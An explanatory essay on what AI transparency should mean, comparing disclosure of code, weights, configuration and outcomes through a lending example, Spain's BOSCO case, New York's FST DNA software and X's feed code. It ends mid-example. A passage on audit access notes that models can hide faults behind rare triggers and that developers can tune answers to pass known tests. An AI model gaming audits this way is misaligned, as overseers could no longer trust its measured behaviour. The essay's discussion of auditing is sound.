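# What AI transparency should consist of: code, weights, or measured impacts

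## What are people asking for when they ask for transparent AI?

Transparency in artificial intelligence means that people outside an organisation can find out how its AI systems work and how those systems affect people. People want it for programs that help government offices decide who receives a benefit, systems that rank posts in social media feeds, and large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Laws require some transparency and companies promise more, but people often mean different things by the word.

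People who ask for transparent AI want different things, as a US Senate hearing in May 2023 showed. Senator Richard Blumenthal wanted AI companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, asked for information about the training data and how the models work. Christina Montgomery of IBM spoke of disclosing the data, the model and its performance. Meehan (2023), in *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability*, sorted such requests into procedures (the algorithms and the policies that govern them), content (the data going in and out) and outcomes (performance and actual effects on people). Each requires different resources, and Meehan found it unclear which would reduce harm most.

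### The layers of a deployed system

An AI system in use has several parts, and its operator can disclose any of them without the others. Suppose a lender uses a model to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan.

The source code is the instructions that people wrote. The lender's code reads three answers from the application form: years in the current job, debts as a share of yearly income, and payments missed in the past two years. It turns them into a score between 0 and 1 and approves the loan if the score reaches a threshold. A separate program trains the model, and neither program contains the numbers that determine whether an applicant is approved.

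The training data are the records the model learns from, here several years of past loans, each marked as repaid or not. The records don't include the people the lender turned away, because it never found out whether they would have repaid.

Training produces the weights. The lender's model has only four, and its whole formula fits on two lines:

z = 1.0 + 0.3 × (years in job) − 2.0 × (debt share) − 0.8 × (missed payments)

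score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose an applicant started her job six months ago, owes 30% of her yearly income and has missed no payments. Her z is 0.55 and her score is 0.63. With five years in the job and the same finances, she would score 0.87. *Representation Fidelity* (2026), a paper on how application forms describe people, takes its example from the same question about time in a job, which puts people who recently changed jobs at a disadvantage even though every applicant answers it. An LLM has billions of weights, and no one can work out its behaviour from them the way one can work out this applicant's score.

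Configuration values are settings kept outside the code, such as the lender's threshold. With the threshold at 0.70, the lender refuses the applicant who scored 0.63. If a manager lowers it to 0.60, she gets the loan without any change to the code, data or weights.

Outputs are the scores and decisions themselves. Across many applicants, they may differ systematically between groups, which is called differential output. For example, the lender might approve 60% of applicants over thirty and 45% of younger ones. This can happen even though the form has no question about age, because younger people have had less time to stay in any job.

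Finally, the lender's decisions affect people in ways that its own files don't record. One refused applicant borrows elsewhere at a higher rate, and another goes without a car and loses a job that required one.

| Layer | What an applicant would learn | What a regulator would learn | What a researcher would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Which answers on the form count | Whether the program reads anything the law forbids | How the lender built and trained the model |
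| Training data | Whether the records include people like her | Whether the lender gathered them lawfully | How past lending decisions skewed the records |
| Weights | How heavily her short time in the job counted | Whether a harmless-looking question has a large effect | How the model would score anyone, real or invented |
| Configuration values | How far she fell short (about one more year in the job) | Whether the lender moved the threshold, and when | How scores turn into decisions |
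| Outputs | Her own result, and how often people like her succeed | Which groups the lender approves less often | Whether the gap remains among people with similar finances |
| Effects on people | What happened to others after a refusal | Whether the harm is serious enough to act on | Whether the decisions caused it, given a fair comparison group |

The columns differ enough that "is this system transparent?" has no single answer. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) starts from that point and defines a system as transparent to a particular role, such as a job candidate, recruiter or auditor, to the degree that the system's structure can settle the questions someone in that role can legitimately ask. The paper develops this definition using a recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before deployment. It points out that a candidate who asks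 why she was rejected is asking about a process that includes hiring criteria, rival candidates and human decisions, so a document about the model alone cannot answer her. Some questions cannot be answered from anything in the system. If the lender's staff override scores without recording why, publishing all the code will not reveal their reasons. The definition deliberately leaves aside whether the person asking can understand the answer.

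### Openness and transparency

Openness means that outsiders can download parts of a system, while transparency means that the public learns what it needs to know. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) defines the terms similarly, with openness as public access to at least a model's weights and transparency as public access to information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that people often conflate the two. They tend to go together, but only loosely. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released the weights of their flagship models but ranked in the bottom half of the 2025 index, while Writer, which kept its weights private, came second.

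Openness also has degrees. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 are examples. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and intermediate versions. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) counts OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), among the models with open weights, data and training pipeline, and calls such models "fully transparent". Terms are often used this loosely, and companies can profit from it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes "open-washing", in which a developer claims the reputation or legal advantages of openness without releasing what anyone would need to study the model properly. One legal advantage, according to the California report, is that the European Union's AI Act exempts open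 models from transparency obligations unless they pose systemic risk.

The lender could post its four weights on a website, and most applicants would understand its decisions no better. It could also release no files but tell each refused applicant how far short she fell and publish its approval rates.

### Black-box and white-box access

Examining a system requires access to it, whether or not the public has that access too. With black-box access, an examiner can only send inputs and see the outputs, roughly as a chatbot user does. White-box access opens up the weights and internal computations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) also includes in it the ability to fine-tune a model, which means training it further, and see what behavior emerges. Grey-box access lies in between. For example, an examiner might see the probabilities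 an LLM assigns to possible next words. Source code, training data and internal test results fall outside this scale, and the paper calls access to them "outside-the-box".

For the lender's model, black-box access is nearly as good as white-box. If the model returns an exact score for each invented application, four well-chosen applications are enough to solve for its four weights. But an LLM accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could test, so tests can miss a fault that appears only on a rare trigger. Casper and colleagues add that a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning stays biased, and that developers who know the tests can adjust the model's answers to pass them.

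Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access, the more limited kind. A black-box test unquestionably measures the behaviour of the system itself. It exposes no trade secrets, still works after the developer replaces the underlying technology, and is inexpensive enough to repeat. They regard black-box access as the minimum that any auditor should get, but concede that it cannot establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. They disagree with Casper and colleagues less than the titles suggest, since both groups would want more access when the stakes are high. But Cen and Alur doubt that an auditor often needs the entire training pipeline, partly because nobody can tailor a large-scale auditing procedure to every system's peculiarities.

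### Who wants what

Some people want developers to release their code, weights, data, or all three. Nathan Lambert, who works on Ai2's open models, argues in Interconnects' *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks* that every part of the training process should be public so that anyone can learn from it and build on it. Thousands of academics who cannot afford to train a leading model could then help to study one, and knowledge would spread beyond a few companies whose power he fears. Lambert admits to taking an extreme position on purpose, to shift where the middle falls. The main attraction of release is that outsiders choose what to study. A researcher with the weights can test for a problem that the developer never thought of or would rather not measure. The approach extends beyond language models; the social network X, for example, has published code for its feed.

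Others would start from results. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose that anyone using an algorithm for socially important decisions should disclose how those decisions fall across demographic groups. They would also require its "error profile", the rates at which it wrongly favours and wrongly rejects members of each group. They argue that neither disclosure gives away trade secrets or helps anyone cheat. A strong disparity would create a presumption in favour of disclosing more, which the operator could rebut by justifying the pattern. They therefore treat impact reporting as a trigger for looking inside the system, not a substitute for it. An earlier law review article, Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, favoured impact statements from companies themselves, and whistleblower protection where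 secrecy shields the code. Measuring results is appealing because people care whether they get the loan, and approval rates mean the same thing whatever technology produced them. But operators have their own reasons to steer attention away from the code. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, made what they call an unsubstantiated claim that input/output auditing would always verify a system's performance better than access to source code.

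Casper and colleagues argue for a third arrangement, in which vetted examiners see what the public does not. Examiners bound by legal duties of confidence might work in a secure room, or run any analysis on a model through an interface that prevents them from copying its weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) outlines four levels of assurance for the most advanced systems. The lowest takes a few weeks and relies on ordinary query access plus a limited amount of non-public information. A more demanding audit lasts months and adds grey-box access, extensive internal documents and staff interviews. Such structured access seems the best option where publication would be dangerous or would ruin a business, although everyone else has to trust the examiner. Lambert also regards it as a complement to openness.

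Sceptics doubt that any kind of disclosure achieves much by itself. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten limits of the transparency ideal. Exposure changes nothing if the exposed party is powerful enough to ignore it. An organisation can comply with a disclosure rule and still hide a damaging record among many harmless ones. The ideal also leaves individuals to find and interpret the information, which goes out of date as the system changes. Even complete access may not bring understanding. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers with access to every file could not say precisely where the fault lay. Ananny and Crawford conclude that accountability requires examining people, institutions and software together, because no single component contains the explanation.

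*Transparent to whom* argues that algorithms cannot be held to account without a critical audience. Meehan describes a possible audience, a funded public agency that commissions independent audits and can fine companies and their leaders. None of this is an argument for secrecy, and Ananny and Crawford grant that holding a system accountable may require access to its code. Their critique is more useful for explaining why a disclosure fails than for choosing between two disclosures, though it does rule out judging either one by how much material is released.

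### Four tests for any disclosure

What does the disclosure reveal? The lender's source code would reveal which answers count, and nothing about who ends up with a loan.

Transparency can take staff time, expose trade secrets, breach privacy, help attackers, and enable gaming, which means manipulating a system to get an undeserved result. Operators readily cite gaming, but Cofone and Strandburg argue that it requires four conditions together. The thing measured must be a loose stand-in for what the operator wants to know; people must be able to change it; the change must be worth the effort or expense; and it must improve the result without making the person any more deserving. An applicant who reads the lender's formula and moves her debts into her brother's name for a week is gaming, whereas paying them off would make her a better risk.

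People who ask for transparency may want outsiders to be able to check what is disclosed. The lender may announce a threshold of 0.70, but applicants have only its word that its computers apply that number today. Zingg and colleagues find that even when an LLM's weights, data and training pipeline are all public, users cannot in practice confirm that the weights came from that data.

People also differ in which disclosures they can use. The refused applicant can act on being told that one more year in her job would be enough. She can't use a file of weights, but a consumer group with a statistician on its staff could learn a good deal from it.

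## When does reading the source code settle the matter?

The lender's source code does not contain the numbers that determine who gets a loan, because the model learned them from past cases. Much government software is simpler. Lawmakers set the conditions for a benefit, programmers write them as instructions, and a computer applies them to each applicant. The source code then contains the whole decision rule, so anyone who can read both the code and the law can compare them condition by condition.

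For software of this kind, people who demand the code have a very good case. Testers learn only how the program treats the applicants they think to try. A written description records what the programmers meant the program to do, which may not be what they built. People who read the code can see how the program treats cases that nobody anticipated.

### How BOSCO decides

Spain's electricity discount for poorer households, the *bono social*, takes 35% off the energy charge for those classed as vulnerable and 50% for those classed as severely vulnerable. Most applicants qualify because their income is below a limit, which depends on household size and can rise for circumstances such as disability or single parenthood. Some people qualify whatever their income, including large families and pensioners who receive the minimum state pension for retirement or permanent disability.

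People apply to an electricity company, which enters their details into BOSCO, a government program in use since November 2017. BOSCO checks the details against official records and reports that the applicant meets the conditions, that the applicant does not meet them, or that it could not complete the check. The company must follow the result. It never sees the applicant's tax data, which protects privacy, but when BOSCO finds that someone does not meet the conditions, it gives no reason, so the company cannot pass one on to the applicant.

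Civio, a non-profit in Madrid that investigates public bodies, began to hear from people who thought BOSCO had wrongly refused them. *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, by the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), describes one, a widowed pensioner who had applied under the income test. Her status entitled her to the discount even if she earned more than the limit, but BOSCO rejected her automatically. Civio later told the courts that the program had refused widows and had required large families to provide a consent form that the rules don't mention.

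Nobody outside the government knows how these errors arose. Suppose, for illustration, that the program checks income first and stops if an applicant is over the limit. It would then never check her pension. A document describing the program could correctly list both routes to the discount without revealing the problem to its readers. A programmer reading the code would see the early stop and could work out who else it affected.

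Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reports that 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries received the discount, when an earlier government had predicted 2.5 million. FSFE reports close to 1.5 million approved out of an estimated 4.5 million who qualified. Neither gap measures the program's mistakes. Civio also blamed the complicated application process and the lack of information about refusals, and reading the code would not show how many people gave up on the form.

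### Seven years of asking

In September 2018 Civio asked the ministry responsible for energy to release BOSCO's technical specification, its test results, the source code in current use, and any other document that explained how it worked. The ministry did not reply, which counts as a refusal. Civio complained to the Council for Transparency and Good Governance, which handles disputes over access to public information. In February 2019 the council ordered the ministry to release everything except the source code, which the council considered the state's intellectual property.

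The ministry handed over two documents. One was a functional analysis of what the program does and how. The other set out the situations an applicant might be in and how the program would respond to each.

The first court to hear Civio's case ruled in December 2021 that those documents were enough. The judge reasoned that they showed how the system worked, and that the rules on the discount determined whether a refusal was lawful, whatever program the government had used to apply them. Anyone who disagreed with a refusal could challenge it and prove that they met the conditions. This is a serious argument, since the widowed pensioner could have won her case with her pension papers and no code. But she would first have had to suspect an error without being told why she was refused, and her victory would not have helped the next person in her position.

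The government also argued that releasing the code would be dangerous. The official in charge of the technology warned that attackers could study the code for undiscovered flaws. They might then gain access to records of applicants' incomes, disabilities or experience of gender-based violence, or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The National Cryptologic Centre, a government security body, argued more broadly that revealing source code makes any program's weaknesses more serious. Spain's National Court accepted all these arguments in April 2024 and dismissed Civio's appeal.

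### What the Supreme Court decided

Civio won at the last stage. On 11 September 2025, Spain's supreme court annulled the earlier decisions and ordered the government to hand over the code (*Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*).

The judges rejected Civio's argument that BOSCO was in effect a regulation written in computer language, and so exempt from copyright like other laws and official acts in Spain. They held that it was a tool for applying regulations, and that copyright protected its code like any other program's. But the transparency act allows officials to withhold information only if the refusal is justified and proportionate, after weighing the public interest in access. The judges found that a mere risk that someone might misuse the code was not enough. Copyright exists largely to let creators recover their investment, and the judges thought this purpose much weaker for a program the state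 had made to carry out a public duty. They added that the government could reduce the risk by attaching conditions, such as a ban on redistribution or a duty of confidentiality.

The security evidence was harder to deal with, because the supreme court could not reopen the lower courts' findings of fact. It accepted that releasing the code creates some risk but rejected the conclusion the lower courts drew from this. It reasoned that if the general danger of revealing code were enough to justify refusal, no one could ever obtain the code of any public program, and parliament had enacted no such blanket exception. The court also noted that BOSCO's code contains no applicant's personal data and that outside scrutiny may lead to repairs. Spain had itself published the code of Radar COVID, its pandemic contact-tracing app.

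The court also disagreed that the functional description was enough. It held that without the code, nobody could check exactly and in detail whether the program's instructions matched the legal conditions. It gave weight to the fact that BOSCO determines a social right, acts automatically and gives no reasons for finding someone ineligible. It also considered that one mistake can affect a great many people and that no independent authority supervised such programs.

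The Tribunal Supremo declared that transparency may *sometimes* require access to source code, and it based the result on the features of the BOSCO case. Civio went further than the judgment when it announced that the ruling now covers any program a public administration uses that affects citizens. The court also did not decide individual refusals. As the legal scholar Susana de la Sierra explains in El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*, people who think the program has wronged them must still seek their own remedy through consumer law. The ruling is not binding outside Spain. FSFE describes a Dutch case in which a volunteer asked for the code of an app for watching parliamentary debates and lost.

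The government has still not complied. According to Civio's management report for 2025, the code had not arrived by the end of that year, and Civio's goals for 2026 include enforcing the judgment. Civio was still waiting more than a year after the ruling, when it wrote *Te van a deber muchas explicaciones*, an appeal for members. So nobody can yet know whether BOSCO contains further errors. Civio found all the errors it has reported without seeing the code.

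### An error that testing missed

In New York, an expert did eventually get to read the code, and found something important. The city's medical examiner had developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to interpret samples containing DNA from several people. The program compares two explanations of a sample, one in which the suspect contributed to it and one in which an unknown person did:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed / probability of the same evidence if an unknown person did

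A ratio of 1,000 means the evidence is a thousand times more probable if the suspect's DNA is present than if it is not. FST calculates a ratio at each of several locations in the genome and multiplies the results. The laboratory had tested the program on hundreds of samples and used it in more than 1,300 criminal cases, while defence lawyers tried for years to see the code.

In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, let a defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, examine the program's source code on condition that he keep the details confidential. He found a function that silently left a location out of the calculation when the genetic variants observed there were, taken together, very common in the population. Suppose three locations give ratios of 10, 10 and 0.2. Multiplied together, they give an overall ratio of 20. Without the third location, which favours the defendant, the overall ratio becomes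 100.

The laboratory had not disclosed this function. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported on the dispute in September 2017 and asked the court to make the code public. Caproni agreed the next month, and ProPublica published it. The laboratory maintained that its results and the program were sound.

Outsiders could now measure what the function did. In *The Right to Confront Your Accusers*, published in 2019, Jeanna Matthews and colleagues ran the code with and without the function on samples from the laboratory's own validation study. The function dropped data in 104 of 439 samples, or 23.7%. The change skewed results towards including people whose DNA was not in the sample.

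Ordinary testing could miss a function like this. A tester who knows whose DNA went into a tube can check whether the program points towards the right people, but has no known correct ratio to compare its answer with. A result of 100 looks as plausible as a result of 20. Adams could find the function because he was reading the program's instructions and did not have to recognise a wrong number. Reading the code did not show how much difference the function made, so Matthews and colleagues needed to run the program to find out.

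### The limits of reading code

There is a mathematical limit to what anyone can learn from code. Suppose a checker could read any benefits program and always correctly determine whether it will ever refuse an eligible person. A programmer could then write a benefits program that runs the checker on its own code and approves everybody if the checker predicts a wrongful refusal, but refuses everybody if it doesn't. The checker would be wrong in both cases, so no such checker can exist.

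Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. Henry Rice later extended the result to essentially every interesting question about what programs do. Deven Desai and Joshua Kroll brought it into legal debate in their 2017 article *Trust But Verify*. They warn lawmakers against assuming that an expert with a program's code can always tell how it will behave, and would rather have developers build important software so that others can check it.

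The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't prevent people from establishing what a particular program does. A competent reader should easily understand a program that compares a household's income with a limit and then looks for a few exemptions. Size is usually a bigger obstacle. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey case decided in 2021, the maker of TrueAllele, a commercial rival to FST, estimated that one person would need more than eight years to read its roughly 170,000 lines of code. He assumed a rate of ten lines an hour and was arguing against disclosure. Reviewers don't read every line with equal care, but few charities could pay for even a fraction of that work.

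Code also leaves out much of what determines a decision. BOSCO could apply the decree perfectly and still refuse an eligible family because a tax record was out of date or an electricity company had mistyped an identity number. *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 article by Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues, discusses lotteries such as the one the United States uses to award some visas. The code can show that the draw is random, but not that officials ran it only once instead of repeating it until they liked the winners. The article concludes that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to demonstrate that a process is fair. It proposes that the operator use cryptography to commit to its rules and inputs in advance, and later prove that it followed them. Even a reader who finds no fault in the code must also know that the computer is running that code.

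Learned models pose a more basic difficulty because the rule they apply is in the weights, not the source code. If two lenders run identical code but train it on different loans, one might approve an applicant who recently changed jobs while the other refuses her. The code would still show what each lender trained its model to predict. The same difficulty affects feeds such as X's, which rely on learned predictions of what each user will do.

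### A formula is not an explanation

Even a complete and readable rule may be of little use to the person it affects. The EU Court of Justice considered this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated the customer too great a risk. The customer asked how the agency had reached that result, and the agency objected that the answer would expose trade secrets.

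EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The judges held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy that duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

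This is compatible with the Spanish ruling, although the Spanish court ordered the release of code and the other court found a formula inadequate. The phone customer wanted to understand one refusal and perhaps contest it, while Civio wanted to know whether BOSCO follows the law for everyone. The Tribunal Supremo observed that the European right to an explanation is different from a right to source code, but does not rule out access to it.

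One sentence, such as "we refused you because your income is above the limit", would help the widowed pensioner more than any amount of code, because she could reply that the limit does not apply to her. But an agency's explanation can be wrong, or can describe the rules as officials believe them to be, and someone with the code can check it.

### Trade secrets, security and gaming

Companies that sell decision software object that releasing their code would hand years of work to competitors. The Tribunal Supremo's answer to the Spanish government does not fully answer this objection, because it relied on the state owning BOSCO and not having built it to compete in a market. For private firms, courts have turned to controlled access. The New Jersey court in *Pickett* ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code to the defence under a protective order, which restricts what the recipients may do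 with it. In the Austrian case, the EU judges required a company that claims trade secrecy to give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

These arrangements protect most of what a company can reasonably want to protect, but the secrecy harms other people. Adams examined FST in 2016, but the public could not read the code until late 2017. Until then, other defendants whose cases had involved the program could not study the function he had found. A government that buys software for decisions about people's rights can avoid much of the conflict by writing a right of inspection into the original contract.

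The security objection is strongest where a program connects to sensitive records, as BOSCO does. An attacker may well find a flaw sooner if they have the code. The Tribunal Supremo replied that scrutiny can also make software safer, but it described this only as a possibility, and it depends on somebody reporting the flaw and the ministry fixing it. Releasing only part of the code answers the objection more convincingly. At the Tribunal Supremo hearing, Civio offered to accept just the part that makes the decision, so that it could check the legal conditions. That part need not include passwords or the instructions for connecting to the tax agency's database. Lower courts had refused to consider a similar request because Civio made it too late in the proceedings. The Tribunal Supremo ordered full access, so it did not need to rely on the narrower request.

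Operators also fear that people who know the rule will cheat. There is little reason to fear this with BOSCO, because the conditions for the discount are already public and an applicant cannot become a pensioner by studying the code. Gaming is also unlikely under Cofone and Strandburg's conditions, since a large family or a minimum pension is what the government wants to detect, not a loose proxy for it. Someone might learn from the code that the program fails to check a document, and exploit that. The ministry would then need to correct the mistake, as it would if the program wrongly refused people.

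The fear that people will exploit published code is more reasonable when officials use software to choose whom to investigate. Kroll and colleagues give the example of tax audits, where a published rule could teach evaders how to avoid being selected. A tax office can let an examiner bound to confidentiality inspect the rule, and it can choose some returns at random so that nobody is certain of avoiding an audit. It could also publish the code but keep the thresholds private. Taxpayers would then know which features of a return can trigger an audit, but not at what levels.

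## What did X's published feed code reveal, and what did it leave out?

Unlike BOSCO and FST, which apply rules that people wrote, the social network X (formerly Twitter) ranks posts mainly by patterns that a model learned from its users' behaviour. X has published more of its feed's code than any other large platform, so it is the best available test of what outsiders can learn from a machine-learned system's source code.

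When someone opens For You, X's default feed, the software gathers a thousand or more recent posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. A model predicts how likely this person is to like each post, reply to it, report it and so on. The software turns those predictions into one score per post:

score = sum, over all actions, of (ranking coefficient × predicted probability of the action)

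The system then adjusts the scores, drops posts that fail certain checks and shows the highest-scoring posts that remain. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, and people at X set the ranking coefficients as configuration values.

### March 2023: code without the model

Twitter published much of its recommendation code on GitHub on 31 March 2023. Twitter's owner, Elon Musk, said that anyone interested would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". According to TechCrunch's *X open sources its algorithm while facing a transparency fine*, he expected the release to be "incredibly embarrassing at first" but to lead to rapid improvement, and he hoped it would earn users' trust.

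The release covered how Twitter gathered, filtered and ranked posts, and how it trained its ranking models, but Twitter withheld the trained weights and the training data. In an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute that year, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained that outsiders therefore could not run the models. This meant they could not use the code to find out why Twitter had recommended a certain post to a certain person, or why some kinds of content spread further than others. He thought every social media platform would face this limit, because releasing the models or the data would violate users' privacy. The data also matter more than the code, since in general two models trained on the same data by different methods behave more alike than two trained by the same method on different data. A programmer told Fortune's Robison (2023) that the release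 had little substance without the trained models.

Narayanan considered the list of ranking coefficients the most important disclosure. Twitter adjusted them too often to keep them in the code, so it published them in a separate file, which it had already revised once by the time he wrote. A like counted 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with 75. A report counted −369, according to a table by PostEverywhere, a company that sells posting software. New York University's CSMaP, a centre that studies social media and politics, mistakenly described a reply as worth 27 reposts, when on these numbers it is worth 27 likes or 13.5 reposts.

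The list let Narayanan draw some conclusions about the feed without running any code. Twitter did not seem to reward posts just because people paused on them. He welcomed this, since people pause on trashy posts they would never choose to share. Negative feedback counted heavily, so users could improve their feeds by marking what they disliked. He argued that publishing such settings is an essential part of transparency, and that platforms could do it without releasing any code.

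The code showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warned that this did not mean the posts reached two to four times as many people. A higher score changes who sees a post, those people's reactions change later predictions, and the final effect varies by user and post. Only Twitter could know the average effect, and only if it had run an experiment to measure it. He also pointed out that Twitter could have announced the boost without publishing its code.

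For most categories of rule-breaking posts, Twitter withheld even the code for training its detection models, because it feared people would use it to evade detection. Narayanan considered this a significant omission, because platforms increasingly demote borderline posts without telling anyone.

### The 2025 update and an audit of it

Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours. The public repository, the online folder that holds the code and its history, received two substantive updates in the next two and a half years, in July 2023 and September 2025. The 2025 update added 65,319 lines and brought Grok, X's own LLM, into the feed. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, examined the resulting code in *A Code-Level Audit of X*.

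Bekavac and Mayer faced roughly 615,000 lines of code. One person would need almost thirty years to read them at ten lines an hour, the rate TrueAllele's maker assumed in the New Jersey case. They instead used what they call a backwards walk. They used X's public statements to list the components that were live or had recently changed. Then they started at the code that assembles the finished timeline and followed each decision upstream to whatever produced it. At each step they checked whether the feed's main program reaches the code, and set aside any code it doesn't reach. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help trace references, and verified every claim against the code themselves. A trail could end inside the repository or at something X had not released, and they recorded the second kind of ending as a dead-end.

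They sorted the components into four tiers:

| Tier | What a reader of the code can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | What the component does, including every number | The feed drops posts more than 48 hours old |
| II. Parameter-dependent | What it does, but not how strongly | A multiplier for posts from strangers, 0.75 unless X has changed it |
| III. Interface only | That a decision happens and what comes out | Grok's labels for each post |
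| IV. Opaque | A name | An internal list of "evergreen" posts |

A single post can involve most of these tiers. For example, the feed may consider showing a paying subscriber's reply to someone who doesn't follow them. The code shows least about the parts that most affect whether the reply appears. The reply must meet an age limit, which is in tier I. The author's subscriber status comes from a user database outside the release, and an unreleased model predicts 15 kinds of engagement. Both the status and the model are in tier III. Tier II contains the coefficients that combine the predictions and two multipliers that lower the score, one because the reader doesn't follow the author and one because the post is a reply. Each multiplier defaults to 0.75, so together they cut the reply's score to 56% if X uses the default values.

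Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends in the published code, including the ranking model, the prompts and definitions behind Grok's labels, the source of the evergreen list, an entire video product, and the switches that determine which components run. They also include the 30 ranking coefficients, which are all set to zero in the public code. A reader could learn that X predicts whether someone will reply to a post or take a screenshot of it, but not which of these X rewards. A reader also couldn't find out what makes Grok label a post "spam" or "slop", or how often those labels are wrong.

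The audit still found things that outside tests would probably never have found. When X has Grok's labels switched on, one of them classifies posts as politically left, right or neutral. In a comment beside it, a programmer wrote that it is "used only for metrics tracking", and nothing in the released code contradicts this. If the comment is right, the label doesn't change the feed, so someone who only watches the feed couldn't detect it. But the software can also log how many posts of each kind it served to a viewer, along with the viewer's user ID. The logging is off by default, and the release does not show whether X has turned it on.

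X's published code no longer shows how much paid verification affects ranking. The 2023 code multiplied subscribers' scores by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for other viewers. By 2025 those multipliers had been removed or sat in code that no longer ran, and the author's verified status had become an input to the ranking model. Verification might now give a larger or smaller advantage than before, or even a penalty. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, by the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, claims that in a later release, biases towards right-wing extremist content are likewise no longer in the source code but in the trained model. The change to verification shows that such a move is possible, but the code cannot establish whether the model has this political bias.

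Old code could also have misled the auditors. The 2025 update left three pipelines from 2023 in the repository, although the new feed never calls them. They refer to 36 parameters that the release no longer defines, including 17 ranking coefficients and the settings for filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. If Bekavac and Mayer had not checked which code the feed calls, they would have reported these as further gaps in the running system. A journalist reading the same unused code might reasonably have reported that X suppresses its competitors.

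They ask X to publish the production values of its coefficients and switches, which would turn tier II components into tier I. They also ask for each LLM component's prompts, its training objectives and the accuracy of each label. They want X to mark which parts of a release are live and to update the release whenever the production system changes. They admit that even this would not make Grok's decisions repeatable, because an LLM may label the same post differently the second time. X generates each label once and stores it, so auditors would also need the stored labels.

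They studied the released code but do not know which parts of it X runs or how often any mechanism acts. They see the list of dead ends mainly as precise requests that researchers with a legal right to X's data could make. Experiments and outside tests can show that a feed favours some content, and the code can then help find the cause.

### A rewritten feed in January and May 2026

On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish all the code that determines which posts and advertisements X recommends, and to repeat this every four weeks with notes on what had changed (PPC Land, 2026). X published the code in a new repository on 20 January. The new feed ranks posts with Phoenix, a model that X adapted from Grok. In its introduction to the code, which the newsletter helloai quotes, X said it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics".

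The January release disclosed less than the 2023 release in one respect, because X withheld the ranking coefficients "for security reasons". It also lacked the trained model and the training data. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called it a "redacted" version of the algorithm in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The pretence troubled him because people might believe the code made it possible to audit X, when it did not. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social networks to test alternative feeds, would have found a complete release very useful. "We have the code to run the algorithm, but we don't have the model," he said. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon wanted the training data, since a model that learns from biased data may stay biased whatever else X builds into it.

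When X published the code the month before, Musk had called the release a victory for transparency. "We know the algorithm is dumb and needs massive improvements," he wrote, but he added that people could watch X struggle to improve it, which no other social media company offered. The comparison is fair, because critics could be this specific about what was missing from X's feed only because the published code includes references to the missing parts, and they have no such list for its competitors. His argument supports publishing unfinished work, but it doesn't explain why X should withhold numbers it had published three years earlier.

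On 15 May X added a program that runs the whole ranking process, according to X's own introduction to the code, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026). Techsoma reported that the release included a small trained version of Phoenix, a download of about 3 gigabytes. This partly answered Lazzaroni's complaint, since outsiders could now run a model from X. X did not add the coefficients it actually uses until August.

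### August 2026: the numbers arrive

In July Musk went further and promised to open X's entire codebase after a security review and invite outsiders to check that the running system matched it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The 13 August release made the public code about 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The release included the code X uses to train and run Phoenix, much of the system for hiding posts, artificial data for experiments and, at last, the ranking coefficients.

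Antipov listed the main coefficients in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). The positive ones are 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for following the author, 5 for a reply, a quotation or a direct message, and 20 for copying the link to share elsewhere. The negative ones are −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for marking a post "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post.

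Suppose the feed is considering one post for two viewers, and take only three actions. The coefficients below are X's; the probabilities are invented.

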